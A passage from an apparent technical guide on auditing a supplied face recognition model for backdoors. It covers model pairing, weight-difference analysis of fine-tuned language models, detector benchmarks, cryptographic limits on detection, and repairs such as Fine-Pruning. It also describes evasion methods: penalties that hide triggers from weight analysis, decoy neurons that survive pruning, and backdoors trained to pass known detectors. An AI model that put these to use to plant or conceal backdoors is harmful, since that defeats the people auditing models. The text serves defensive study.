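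### Asking whether a second model agrees

An auditor can compare two models' answers without knowing where a backdoor sits in the weights. If the contractor's model identifies a masked face as person 12 and an unrelated model identifies the same picture as person 57, at least one of them is wrong. If both models classify the same employees, the auditor can compare the names without further preparation.

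Embedding models are harder to compare because each has its own arrangement of faces. The same photograph might give (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another although both recognise the person perfectly. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* solves this with a linear map that translates one model's embedding $e_1$ into the other's arrangement:

$$\hat e_2 = W e_1 + c$$

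The agreement score is the cosine similarity between $\hat e_2$ and the embedding $e_2$ that the second model computes from the same picture.

To see how the map exposes a backdoor, suppose the contractor's model represents person 57 as (1, 0) and person 12 as (0, 1). In the second model everything is turned by 90 degrees, so the same people are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The right map is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = 0$$

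The contractor's model's embedding of a bare-faced photograph of person 57 translates to (0, 1), exactly what the second model gives, so the score is 1. When person 57 puts on the patterned mask, the contractor's model outputs person 12's embedding, (0, 1), which translates to (−1, 0). The second model doesn't have the backdoor and still gives something close to (0, 1), so the score falls to about 0.

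For embeddings of 512 numbers, $W$ and $c$ contain 262,656 learned numbers. Roughly 13,000 photographs from a public collection were enough to learn them, and this took seconds on an ordinary graphics processor. The photographs don't have to be labeled with names, because the map only has to reproduce the second model's embedding of each picture. The auditor doesn't need either model's training data.

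The researchers paired FaceNet with a ready-made model of a different design from the InsightFace project. They trained 23 FaceNets with a large checkerboard on the cheek as the trigger and six with a small white square. Each backdoor let one person pass as one other person. An alarm goes off when the agreement score falls below a threshold, set so that a fixed share of ordinary photographs would also cause an alarm. The table gives the share of checkerboard photographs that should have caused an alarm but did not.

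| Second model | Translated model | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 1.5% | 0% |
| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 49.3% | 12.8% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 36.6% | 1.9% |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 31.2% | 2.0% |

The last row shows that the comparison can work even when both models have backdoors. The two FaceNets had different backdoors, so a picture that activated one model's backdoor left the other model mostly unaffected, and their outputs differed. To defeat the comparison, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger with the same people in both models. This is unlikely if the models come from unrelated suppliers, but quite possible if both suppliers started from the same public model or collected images from the same poisoned source.

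Pairs of the same design agreed more closely on ordinary faces, which probably explains why a clean FaceNet missed so little. The company will more likely have to use a model of a different design, as in the InsightFace rows. Some of the misses may be due to weak backdoors. In some models the trigger did not move the impostor's embedding close to the victim's, and the researchers expect a more effective backdoor to cause a larger disagreement.

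Anything that covers part of the face can also make clean models disagree. When both models were clean, the checkerboard caused an alarm on 2% to 4% of photographs at the stricter threshold and on 27% to 31% at the looser one. A face mask covers much more than a checkerboard on one cheek, so alarms on masked faces would be common even without a backdoor. The company should compare each patterned mask with a plain one of the same cut. If the plain mask causes alarms for 15 of 50 wearers and the patterned one for 48, the pattern is probably causing the extra alarms.

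Model pairing needs no guess about what the trigger looks like, but it can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is in the picture. In an audit, it makes the photographs of masks, hats and glasses more useful. The auditor can also test pictures of strangers, since nobody has to know the right name. It should catch the kind of backdoor that makes people in the same mask match one another, even if the contractor's model places them far from every enrolled employee, because the second model still separates them. (The same comparison can run at the door, where an attacker would supply the trigger.)

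A disagreement between two models does not show which one is wrong, but a third model can help settle that. Two models may also agree and both be wrong, because some optimised patterns cause errors in many untampered models, possibly the same errors.

The contractor's model in the running example outputs names, not embeddings. *Model Pairing* suggests that the activations just before the final scores could replace an embedding when two classifiers have different classes, but does not test this.

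### If the contractor started from a public model

Few contractors train a face model from nothing. If this one fine-tuned a public model that the company trusts, the auditor can subtract the public weights from the delivered ones:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{delivered}} - W_{\text{public}}$$

The difference $\Delta W$ contains only what the contractor's training changed. If the contractor trained only the last few layers, $\Delta W$ is zero everywhere else, and the auditor can concentrate on those layers. If the difference is large in every layer and the two sets of weights are unrelated, the contractor's account of where the model came from is probably false. The final layer, with its 100 employee names, has no counterpart in the public model to subtract.

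Two studies from 2026 show how much such a difference can reveal, but both concern language models, whose triggers are words. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger phrase without running the suspect. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model that Khilar used in most of the experiments has a vocabulary of about 49,000. For each token $k$, the method takes the input $x_k$ that the token produces at a given layer of the trusted model and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

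$$\sigma_k = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z_k = \frac{\sigma_k - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement among clean fine-tunes of the trusted model. The correction is essential because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever its purpose. In two unrelated clean models, the raw values $\sigma_k$ had a correlation of 0.78. After the correction, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

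An attacker who knows the formula can evade the method. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's own $\sigma_k$ to the training loss, the method failed on both triggers tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. The largest model in the study had half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites work in which the AUC of another weight-based detector for language models fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

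*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers a team that, much like the company in the example, receives a fine-tuned version of a model it trusts. A script condenses the difference between the two models' weights into one page that lists the most affected tokens, and a large language model (LLM) judges whether the page shows anything the team did not ask for. The LLM flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the supplier had delivered the changes as a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the original weights, the LLM flagged none of 48 backdoored models. A quick check that ran both models on six example tasks and compared their outputs did better, flagging 46 of the 47 backdoored models in the first group and 41 of the 48 delivered as adapters.

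These methods would work on face models only if the public model is free of the backdoor, because otherwise subtraction would remove the evidence. The company would also have to produce a few clean fine-tunes with similar settings to show what normal changes look like. Khilar needed only about five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model, but two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate caused false alarms until the method rescaled their weight changes.

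Images also have no vocabulary. A program can score 49,000 tokens, but nobody can list every pattern that might appear on a mask. The nearest substitute is to draw a large collection of masks and other accessories on ordinary faces, run those pictures through the public model to obtain $x_k$, and rank the accessories by $z_k$. The auditor would again have to guess at the trigger, and no published test shows that this method works.

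The trace would also have to be in the layers the auditor examines. Khilar's method looks at early layers, but the little evidence from face models points to late ones. Unnervik fine-tuned two face recognition networks, VGGFace and LightCNN, with poisoned images whose trigger was a single bright pixel, and found the weight changes concentrated near the output. Unnervik used only one network of each design and did not compare them with networks fine-tuned on clean images, so the changes may just show where fine-tuning has the most effect.

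The simplest comparison is to pair the delivered model with the trusted public model. The two have the same design, and pairing missed the fewest triggers when the designs matched. The company can also test its methods before relying on them. It can fine-tune the public model on its employees' photographs, add poisoned images of a mask it has chosen, and see whether the weight analysis or the pairing exposes the backdoor.

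## How far a clean result can be trusted

When an audit finds nothing, either the model has no backdoor or the methods missed it. To judge how likely a miss is, the auditor has to know how often each method fails, and researchers can measure that only on models whose makers know whether there is a backdoor.

### What TrojAI measured

Most of the available measurements come from TrojAI. Its test teams trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and split each round's models into three groups. They published the first group with the answers so that the competing research teams could develop detectors on it. They kept the other two secret, using the second for scoring and the third to check whether good scores held up on further models. The image classification round of February 2021 had 1,007 models in the published group and 288 in each secret one.

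*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, which the organisers ran on the secret models before posting the results on a public leaderboard. According to Reese and colleagues, the program had no network access during a run, and a team could submit again after roughly 12 hours. The scores therefore measure how well a detector works without human supervision. A human auditor might do better, for example by noticing that a recovered patch resembles lettering.

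For each model, a detector had to give a probability $p$ that the model had a backdoor. In TrojAI's early rounds, the score was the average of $-\log p$ for backdoored models and $-\log(1-p)$ for clean ones, so lower was better. A detector that always answered 50% scored 0.69, and a team had to reach 0.345 to beat a round. Giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of a backdoor scored 6.9 for that model, ten times the score for answering 50%. Teams spent a lot of time making their probabilities less extreme to avoid such penalties. TrojAI later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

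The best trigger inversion methods had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 in the first four image rounds, and a weight analysis method reached 0.99 in a later one. The share of backdoored models a detector catches depends not only on its AUC but also on the score above which the company raises an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. The table shows this trade-off, assuming for simplicity that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width.

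| AUC | Backdoors caught at 10% false alarms | Backdoors caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.965 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.90 misses three in ten backdoors, even if the company accepts false alarms on one in ten clean models.

The test teams also made the task easier than a real audit. They tried to build models that were very accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples, so that an alarm would point to a backdoor rather than an ordinary weakness. They set aside more than 28,000 other models, some as spares and some because their accuracy did not meet the requirements. The contractor's model has not gone through this selection, so a detector may well raise more false alarms on models like it.

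### Detectors that fit only their own test

A detector can do well on the models it learned from and badly on new ones. Reese and colleagues checked for this in the February 2021 round by running each submission on all three groups of models. One team, which included researchers from Purdue and Rutgers, submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones. Its next version did worse on the published models but well enough on the secret ones to beat the round. Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the secret test group through repeated submissions.

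Many detectors did well only on the round they were built for, even though the rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 all concerned image classifiers. One team's December detectors worked on the December models but generalised poorly to the other two rounds. The Purdue and Rutgers team improved over time, and its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

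Adapting a technique to a different domain is even harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques for images often fail on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt them even when the basic idea stayed the same. TrojAI's rounds covered image classification, object detection, language, malware detection and reinforcement learning, but not face recognition.

Even within one round, the tests cover few of the possible cases. For February 2021, Reese and colleagues counted about 900 million combinations of the settings they could control, such as the kind and size of the trigger, but they had around 300 models to analyse.

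The company therefore can't apply an error rate from the leaderboard to the contractor's file. It can get a better estimate from the trial described earlier, in which it plants its own mask backdoors in a public face model and checks whether its methods find them. If it plants 20 and a method finds 18, the 95% confidence interval for that method's detection rate is about 68% to 99%, but this applies only to backdoors of the kind planted, and the contractor's could be of another kind.

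### When the attacker tries to avoid detection

Error rates also depend on whether the attacker tried to evade the detector. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition that tested this. The organisers trained 3,000 small networks to classify digits, objects and traffic signs. They put backdoors in half of them, and trained those to resemble clean networks and to ignore patterns merely similar to the trigger.

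| Task | Best existing method | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target label | 56% | 99% |
| Locate the trigger (overlap with the true area) | 7% | 28% |
| Detect backdoors that other entrants had designed to evade detection (AUC) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The last row comes from a separate final round. Some entrants had first acted as attackers, each training 200 backdoored digit classifiers to get past three known detectors. The best of those detectors had an AUC of 0.94 on ordinary backdoors, but none did better than guessing on the most successful entries. The organisers then used one of the top three attack methods to train the backdoored half of 1,000 new networks. Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD did poorly on them, but two teams separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones perfectly.

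The winning detectors in the first and last rows worked directly on the weights. One used little more than simple summary statistics for each layer. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still find a backdoor that evades existing ones.

That is less encouraging for the company than for researchers. In the main detection task, entrants could learn from 1,000 labelled networks made in the same way as the ones they had to judge, and most winning entries used different methods for different kinds of network. The company has one file and no labelled examples of its contractor's work. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm are also public, so a contractor can run them before delivery and change the backdoor until the model passes. If the contractor does this, a pass from a well-known detector is weaker evidence that the model is clean than the detector's measured error rate suggests.

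### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some alarms come from models that nobody tampered with. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn shortcuts from their data that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. For image classifiers, the test teams looked for possible weaknesses of this kind, then probed them with optimised patches.

The natural backdoor described earlier, in which person 12 is the only employee who wears a mask in the training photographs, will often be weaker than a planted one. The masked photographs all show person 12's eyes and forehead too, whereas poisoned images show the trigger on many different people. But the model may still link masks to person 12 strongly enough to misidentify other mask wearers as person 12.

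Trigger inversion can't by itself distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural one. An alarm caused by a natural backdoor is false if the auditor is checking whether the contractor tampered with the model, but correct if the auditor is deciding whether to install it, because a stranger in a mask can get through the door whether or not the backdoor was planted.

Whoever plants a backdoor knows its trigger from the start, but an attacker can use a natural backdoor only after discovering its trigger, either by accident or by searching the model or one trained on similar data. Changing suppliers may not remove a natural backdoor, since the new model could have learned the same shortcut from the same public photographs.

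This changes how to interpret the accessory search by Raj and colleagues, which flagged an average of 94% of the backdoored models and half of the clean ones. If real accessories fool the flagged models as the digital ones did, the company should not use any of those models to control a door, whoever made them.

### What an alarm or a pass is worth

How much a result means depends on how common backdoors were to begin with. Nobody knows the true share, so take 1% as an illustration, along with a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

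| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

About 8% of the alarms are correct (90 of 1,080). An alarm is therefore a good reason to delay installation and investigate, but it is far from proof that the contractor did anything wrong. Of the 8,920 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, so a pass cuts the risk from one in 100 to about one in 900.

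The calculation is shorter with odds, the ratio of the two probabilities. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}, \qquad \text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

Here a pass divides the odds by nine and an alarm multiplies them by nine, whatever the starting point.

| Chance of a backdoor before the test | After an alarm | After a pass |
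|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

The last row matches TrojAI's test groups, about half of which had backdoors. Alarms were therefore right much more often in the competition than they would be for a company that checks mostly clean models. The middle row might suit a company with some reason for suspicion, such as a contractor's refusal to say where the training photographs came from.

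The accessory search detects 94% of backdoored models but also raises false alarms on 50% of clean ones. If the chance of a backdoor was 1% beforehand, an alarm would be right less than 2% of the time. A pass would still lower that chance to about 0.1%, almost the same as with the better detector, because the search misses so few backdoored models. A method that raises many false alarms can therefore help rule out backdoors, provided that its detection rate is accurate. The 94% may be too high for other triggers, because Raj and colleagues' search collection contained the same kinds of accessory as the attacker's.

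A pass is no evidence that the model is clean if the detector can't find the kind of trigger the attacker used. The next table varies the detection rate while keeping the 1% starting chance and the 10% false alarm rate fixed.

| Share of such backdoors that the detector catches | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 70% | 0.34% |
| 30% | 0.78% |
| 10% | 1.00% |
| 0% | 1.11% |

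At 10%, the detector flags backdoored models as often as clean ones, so the result contains no information. At 0%, a pass slightly raises the probability of a backdoor, since the detector flags only clean models. The last row is realistic, since Neural Cleanse flagged none of Wenger and colleagues' bandana models.

A detector can have a good average and still fail in this way. Suppose half of the 100 backdoored models have small patches as triggers and half have worn objects, and the detector catches 90% of the first kind but only 10% of the second. It misses 5 patches and 45 worn triggers. Among the 8,960 models that pass, the overall risk of a backdoor has fallen from 1% to about 0.56%, but the risk of a worn trigger is still 0.5%.

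A second detector helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one misses. If two independent detectors each catch 90% of backdoors and falsely flag 10% of clean models, a clean result from both reduces a 1% risk to about 0.012%. If the second misses every backdoor that the first missed, the risk is about 0.12%. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm both look for an abnormally small patch, so both are likely to miss a trigger that is a face mask. Passing both a search for small patches and a test with real masks is stronger evidence, because the two methods have much less in common.

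### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not remove all of the remaining doubt. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a supplier can plant a backdoor in some models that no efficient test of the weights can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain simple networks, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves it for standard image classifiers that separate their classes by a sufficient margin. An efficient test is any test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, so the proofs also cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

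The company therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting the weights if the supplier is both hostile and highly skilled. A pass is still evidence that the model has none of the backdoors people ordinarily build.

The proofs don't show that backdoors made with a standard recipe are hard to find, and the competition entrants found backdoors that their designers had deliberately disguised. The proofs also assume an attacker who controls the training or the finished weights. The contractor and a download host have that control, but a data supplier who slips in a few dozen photographs does not. Goldwasser and colleagues think that attacks through poisoned data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable.

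The triggers in the proofs are slight changes to an input's numbers, whereas a worn object has to work through a camera in changing light. Neither result establishes that a worn trigger can have the same protection, though nobody has ruled it out. An attacker hardly needs that protection while a simple bandana defeats a common detector. The company will reduce its risk more by testing many masks than by worrying about cryptography.

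Instead of the company inspecting the result, the contractor could in principle prove that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and that producing it takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also suits only a contractor who supplies computing power, because a company that hired the contractor for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

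### A defender who also sees the picture

These limits apply to an auditor who has the model but not the trigger. At the door, the attacker has to show the trigger to the camera. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who receives both a model and one input and has to decide whether that input activates a backdoor. They describe the problem as a game. For the door, with the model reduced to a yes-or-no question such as "is this person 12?", it goes as follows:

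1. The attacker chooses an honest model $f$ and the range of photographs that the camera takes.
2. Chance selects one of those photographs, $x^*$, as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second model $f^*$ of the same general kind, which gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but differs from it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all photographs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random photograph or $f^*$ with $x^*$, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

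The defender can read the model's full description and run it on further random photographs. Guessing wins half the time.

A defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random in step 2. If the attacker could choose the trigger, either model could pass as the honest one and the other as its backdoored version, and the defender could not tell which was which. The attacker also has to commit to $f$ before learning $x^*$. Otherwise, the attacker could start from a model that already had a backdoor at $x^*$ and hand over the repaired version as $f^*$.

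How well the defender can do depends on how flexible this kind of model is. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that such models can label in every possible way. A rule of the form "yes if the number is above a limit" has a VC dimension of 1. It can give either answer for a single number, but it can't say yes to 3 and no to 5. For models with VC dimension $D$, and with no limit on computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

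$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(D\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/D$.

The defence that achieves this learns a replacement for the suspect model. Suppose $D$ is 1,000 and the two models, $f$ and $f^*$, differ on at most one photograph in a million. The defender labels nearly 200,000 random photographs with the suspect's answers and uses them to predict the answer on the photograph in question. There is at most a 20% chance that the sample contains any photograph on which the two models differ. If it contains none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect's answer. With enough repetitions, this fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

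The method works because the attacker had to leave nearly all of the model's answers unchanged, so ordinary photographs contain almost no trace of the backdoor for the replacement to learn. The best-known way to make the predictions is impractically slow, but a faster one exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn models of this kind from examples. Efficient defence does not require efficient learning, since Christiano and colleagues construct a set of functions that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

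Defending a decision tree can take much less computation than learning one. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits and the tree has 1,000 branches. Only about one input in a million follows any particular branch of 20 tests, so a random input ends up on a branch at least that long no more than about 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on $x^*$ but on fewer than one input in $2^{40}$ overall. They disagree on every input that follows the same branch as $x^*$ in both trees, so those two branches must have more than 40 tests between them, and at least one must have more than 20. Because $x^*$ was chosen at random after $f$ was fixed, the long branch is almost certainly in $f^*$. The defender therefore only has to count the tests that the suspect tree applies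 to the input.

No comparable check exists for neural networks. Christiano and colleagues hoped that looking for rare internal patterns might work for logical formulas, but they give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which a backdoored formula produces no rare pattern at any step. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the very broad class of all logic circuits of moderate size. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing its behaviour, can hide the backdoor even from a defender who is looking at the trigger.

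The game only partly matches the situation at the company's door. A network with millions of weights generally has a VC dimension in the millions or more, so for the theorem to apply, masked faces would have to be much rarer than one photograph in a million. That might be true in an office where nobody wears masks. But the attacker designed the patterned mask rather than drawing it at random from the camera's usual photographs, and there is no particular reason to expect replacement models trained only on bare faces to be right about a masked one. The theorem therefore gives the company no guarantee, though it supports comparing the answers of the contractor's model at the door with those of other models.

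### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their result that a defender may not need to decide whether a model has a backdoor, and they call for methods that neutralise backdoors without identifying them.

The simplest defence is to run the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combine the answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues find that this works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. A face mask greatly changes thousands of pixels, and noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide the face too.

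Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that adding noise to a suspicious input tests the model only near that input, where an attacker can corrupt all the answers without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. They propose instead querying the model far from the input, at points the attacker can't predict.

One example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the defender picks a random number, such as 57, and uses the program to compute 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. The answers are 77 and 73, which the program then adds to get 50. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the result is right more than half the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program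 is always wrong about 20 + 30 itself.

The same approach works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a straight-line function. Suppose the correct function is $y = 2x + 1$ and the attacker has made the model output 100 at $x = 3$. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 5 and 8, and gets 11 and 17. The line through them gives 7 at $x = 3$, which is correct. When the input has many numbers instead of one, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input, chosen so that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. The attacker can't corrupt many such points without ruining the model's accuracy, so the defender can repeat this with many pairs and take the median result to limit the effect of the few bad points.

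This guarantees that the defender's output will be essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so a malicious choice of model makes no difference. It does not guarantee that every output is correct. The guarantee requires the delivered model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, which the defender usually has to assume.

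The straight-line method needs no labelled examples to produce an answer, and it uses the same number of queries however many input numbers there are. Learning the function from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are input numbers. However, the method amplifies the model's errors. With $n$ input numbers, the proof requires the delivered model to be about $20n$ times as precise as the answer the defender wants, which is a factor of three million for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth somewhat when the errors in the true labels are random and not malicious. They also extend the method to curves described by polynomials, but the errors then grow much faster.

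A second method produces a complete clean model. It applies to functions of many yes-or-no inputs, each coded as 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of terms, each a product of some of the inputs. Suppose every weight in the true function is either zero or at least 0.3 in size. If the delivered model is close enough to the truth, each of its weights is within 0.1 of the true one. The real terms then have weights of at least 0.2 in size and the others at most 0.1, so the defender can tell them apart. A standard algorithm finds the real terms by querying the model. The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from independent labelled examples. Only the list of terms comes from the supplier's model, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list.

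The assumptions here differ from those of the detection game in ways that matter for a face mask.

| | Detection game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input to attack | Chance | The attacker |
| Access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| What the defender produces | A verdict on one input | A safe answer, or a clean model |

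Removal without detection is closer to the company's situation, because the attacker it considers may choose the most damaging input. But the relationship between a face's pixels and a name is far from linear, and photographs of faces are far from uniformly distributed over all possible images. No published proof of this kind covers a face recognition model.

Some restriction on the task is also unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the supplier's model is no more useful than collecting labelled examples. Removing the backdoor then takes about as much work as training a new model, and a company able to do that doesn't need the supplier's model.

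## Deciding whether to reject, repair or restrict the model

After the tests, the company can reject the contractor's model, try to repair it, or install it and restrict its use. The choice depends on how likely a backdoor is given the test results and how much damage a misidentification could do.

A rough calculation shows how the two interact. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has a backdoor and somebody uses it, $L$ the loss that would follow, and $C$ the cost of getting another model. Rejecting the model is cheaper if

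$$pL > C$$

Suppose a replacement costs \$50,000. If a break-in through the door would cost \$2 million, the company should reject the model when $p$ is above 2.5%. If the model only sorts holiday photographs and a wrong name wastes a few minutes, no value of $p$ justifies the expense. If the model is used at a border and could cause a \$500 million loss, the threshold is 0.01%, and none of the tests so far can establish that $p$ is that low.

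| Finding | Photo sorting | Door access | Border control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger: most people who wear one object get the same wrong name | Repair or replace the model, and correct names by hand until then | Reject the model | Reject the model and re-examine everything from the same source |
| A suspicious score that nobody can explain | Use the model and watch for a name that turns up too often | Delay installation, repeat the tests with new people and other models, and reject if the doubt remains | Reject the model |
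| Nothing found | Use the model | Install it with restrictions | Use it only alongside a separately sourced model and an officer |

The first row covers natural backdoors as well as planted ones. Repair appears only under photo sorting because the known repairs often leave part of a backdoor in place, and the company can't measure how much remains.

### Further training on clean images

The simplest repair is *fine-tuning*, which means training the delivered model a little longer on trigger-free photographs with the right names. The hope is that the model will forget the backdoor, but there may be nothing to make it forget. In the earlier invented example, a unit $h$ detected the patterned mask and added $wh$ to the score for person 12. The slope of the loss for that weight is

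$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = (p_{12} - [12 = y])\,h$$

On a bare face $h$ is 0, so the slope is 0 too. Training on bare-faced photographs therefore leaves $w$ at 15, however many the company uses. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explains the failures of fine-tuning in the same way.

Even so, fine-tuning worked on their face model, which recognised 1,283 people and had a pair of digitally drawn sunglasses as its trigger. Attack success fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy on images without the trigger stayed at 97.8%. Wang and colleagues used clean images to fine-tune a model trained on the same collection of faces, but with a small white square in the corner of the picture as its trigger. The attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 97.2% before.

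The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained until the model stopped improving, while Wang and colleagues made a single pass over a tenth of the training images. The triggers may also matter. A unit that responds to sunglasses probably also responds to dark eyes or eyebrows, so training on clean photographs can change its weights, whereas nothing on a bare face resembles a white square in the corner. If so, a face mask is more like the sunglasses, but neither group tested one.

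### Removing quiet neurons

Fine-Pruning deals with the inactive units first:

1. Run clean photographs through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the quietest neuron, measure accuracy on clean photographs, and repeat until accuracy drops below a chosen limit.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean photographs to recover the lost accuracy.

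Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack's success rate falls sharply. After that, it starts to remove neurons that the ordinary task needs. In the three models that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor no longer worked well once they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

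An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor survive step 2. The attacker prunes a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, adjusted to stay inactive. The defender's pruning removes these decoys first. On a face model prepared this way, accuracy on clean photographs fell below 23% before pruning alone had any effect on the backdoor. Step 3 solves this problem because the backdoor now shares its neurons with the ordinary task, so training on clean photographs can change them.

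The table gives attack success rates for the ordinary attack and for the one designed to survive pruning.

| Task and attack | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning expected | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Spoken digits, pruning expected | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
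| Traffic signs, pruning expected | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points and took minutes. The traffic sign attack was harder to stop because any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

These are good results, but they come from digital triggers. Wenger and colleagues left Fine-Pruning out of their tests with real objects because it requires a trusted set of clean photographs, which they assumed the defender lacked. They found that worn objects activate many of the same neurons as bare faces. Pruning would therefore remove less of the backdoor and leave more for fine-tuning to remove.

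Liu and colleagues also admit that an attacker might find weights from which further training on clean data never removes the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise is certain to erase the backdoor, but the company would then effectively be training a new model from scratch.

### Training on the trigger with the right names

If the company has found a trigger, it can train the model to ignore that trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images, pasted the patch recovered by Neural Cleanse onto a fifth of them, kept the correct names, and trained the model for one pass. A photograph of person 57 with the patch is now labelled "57". Unit $h$ is active and the model still gives person 12 a probability close to 1, so the slope for $w$ is also close to 1 and training lowers $w$.

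Tests on four face models show how much the patch adds. An attacker had poisoned the training data of two models and retuned particular neurons in the other two.

| Face model and trigger | Attack success before | After clean images only | After images with the recovered patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,283 people, white square | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| 65 people, white square | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
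| 2,622 people, coloured square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 2,622 people, watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

Benign accuracy rose slightly in the first two models and by more than seven points in the others, where the attack had lowered it. The largest loss in the study was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. For the model that recognizes 65 people, the researchers used all the training images because there were so few.

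The company has no training images from the contractor, but it can use its own photographs for this repair. If the trigger was found in the session with real masks, the company doesn't need a recovered patch either. It can train the model on the pictures of employees in the suspicious mask, labeled with their correct names.

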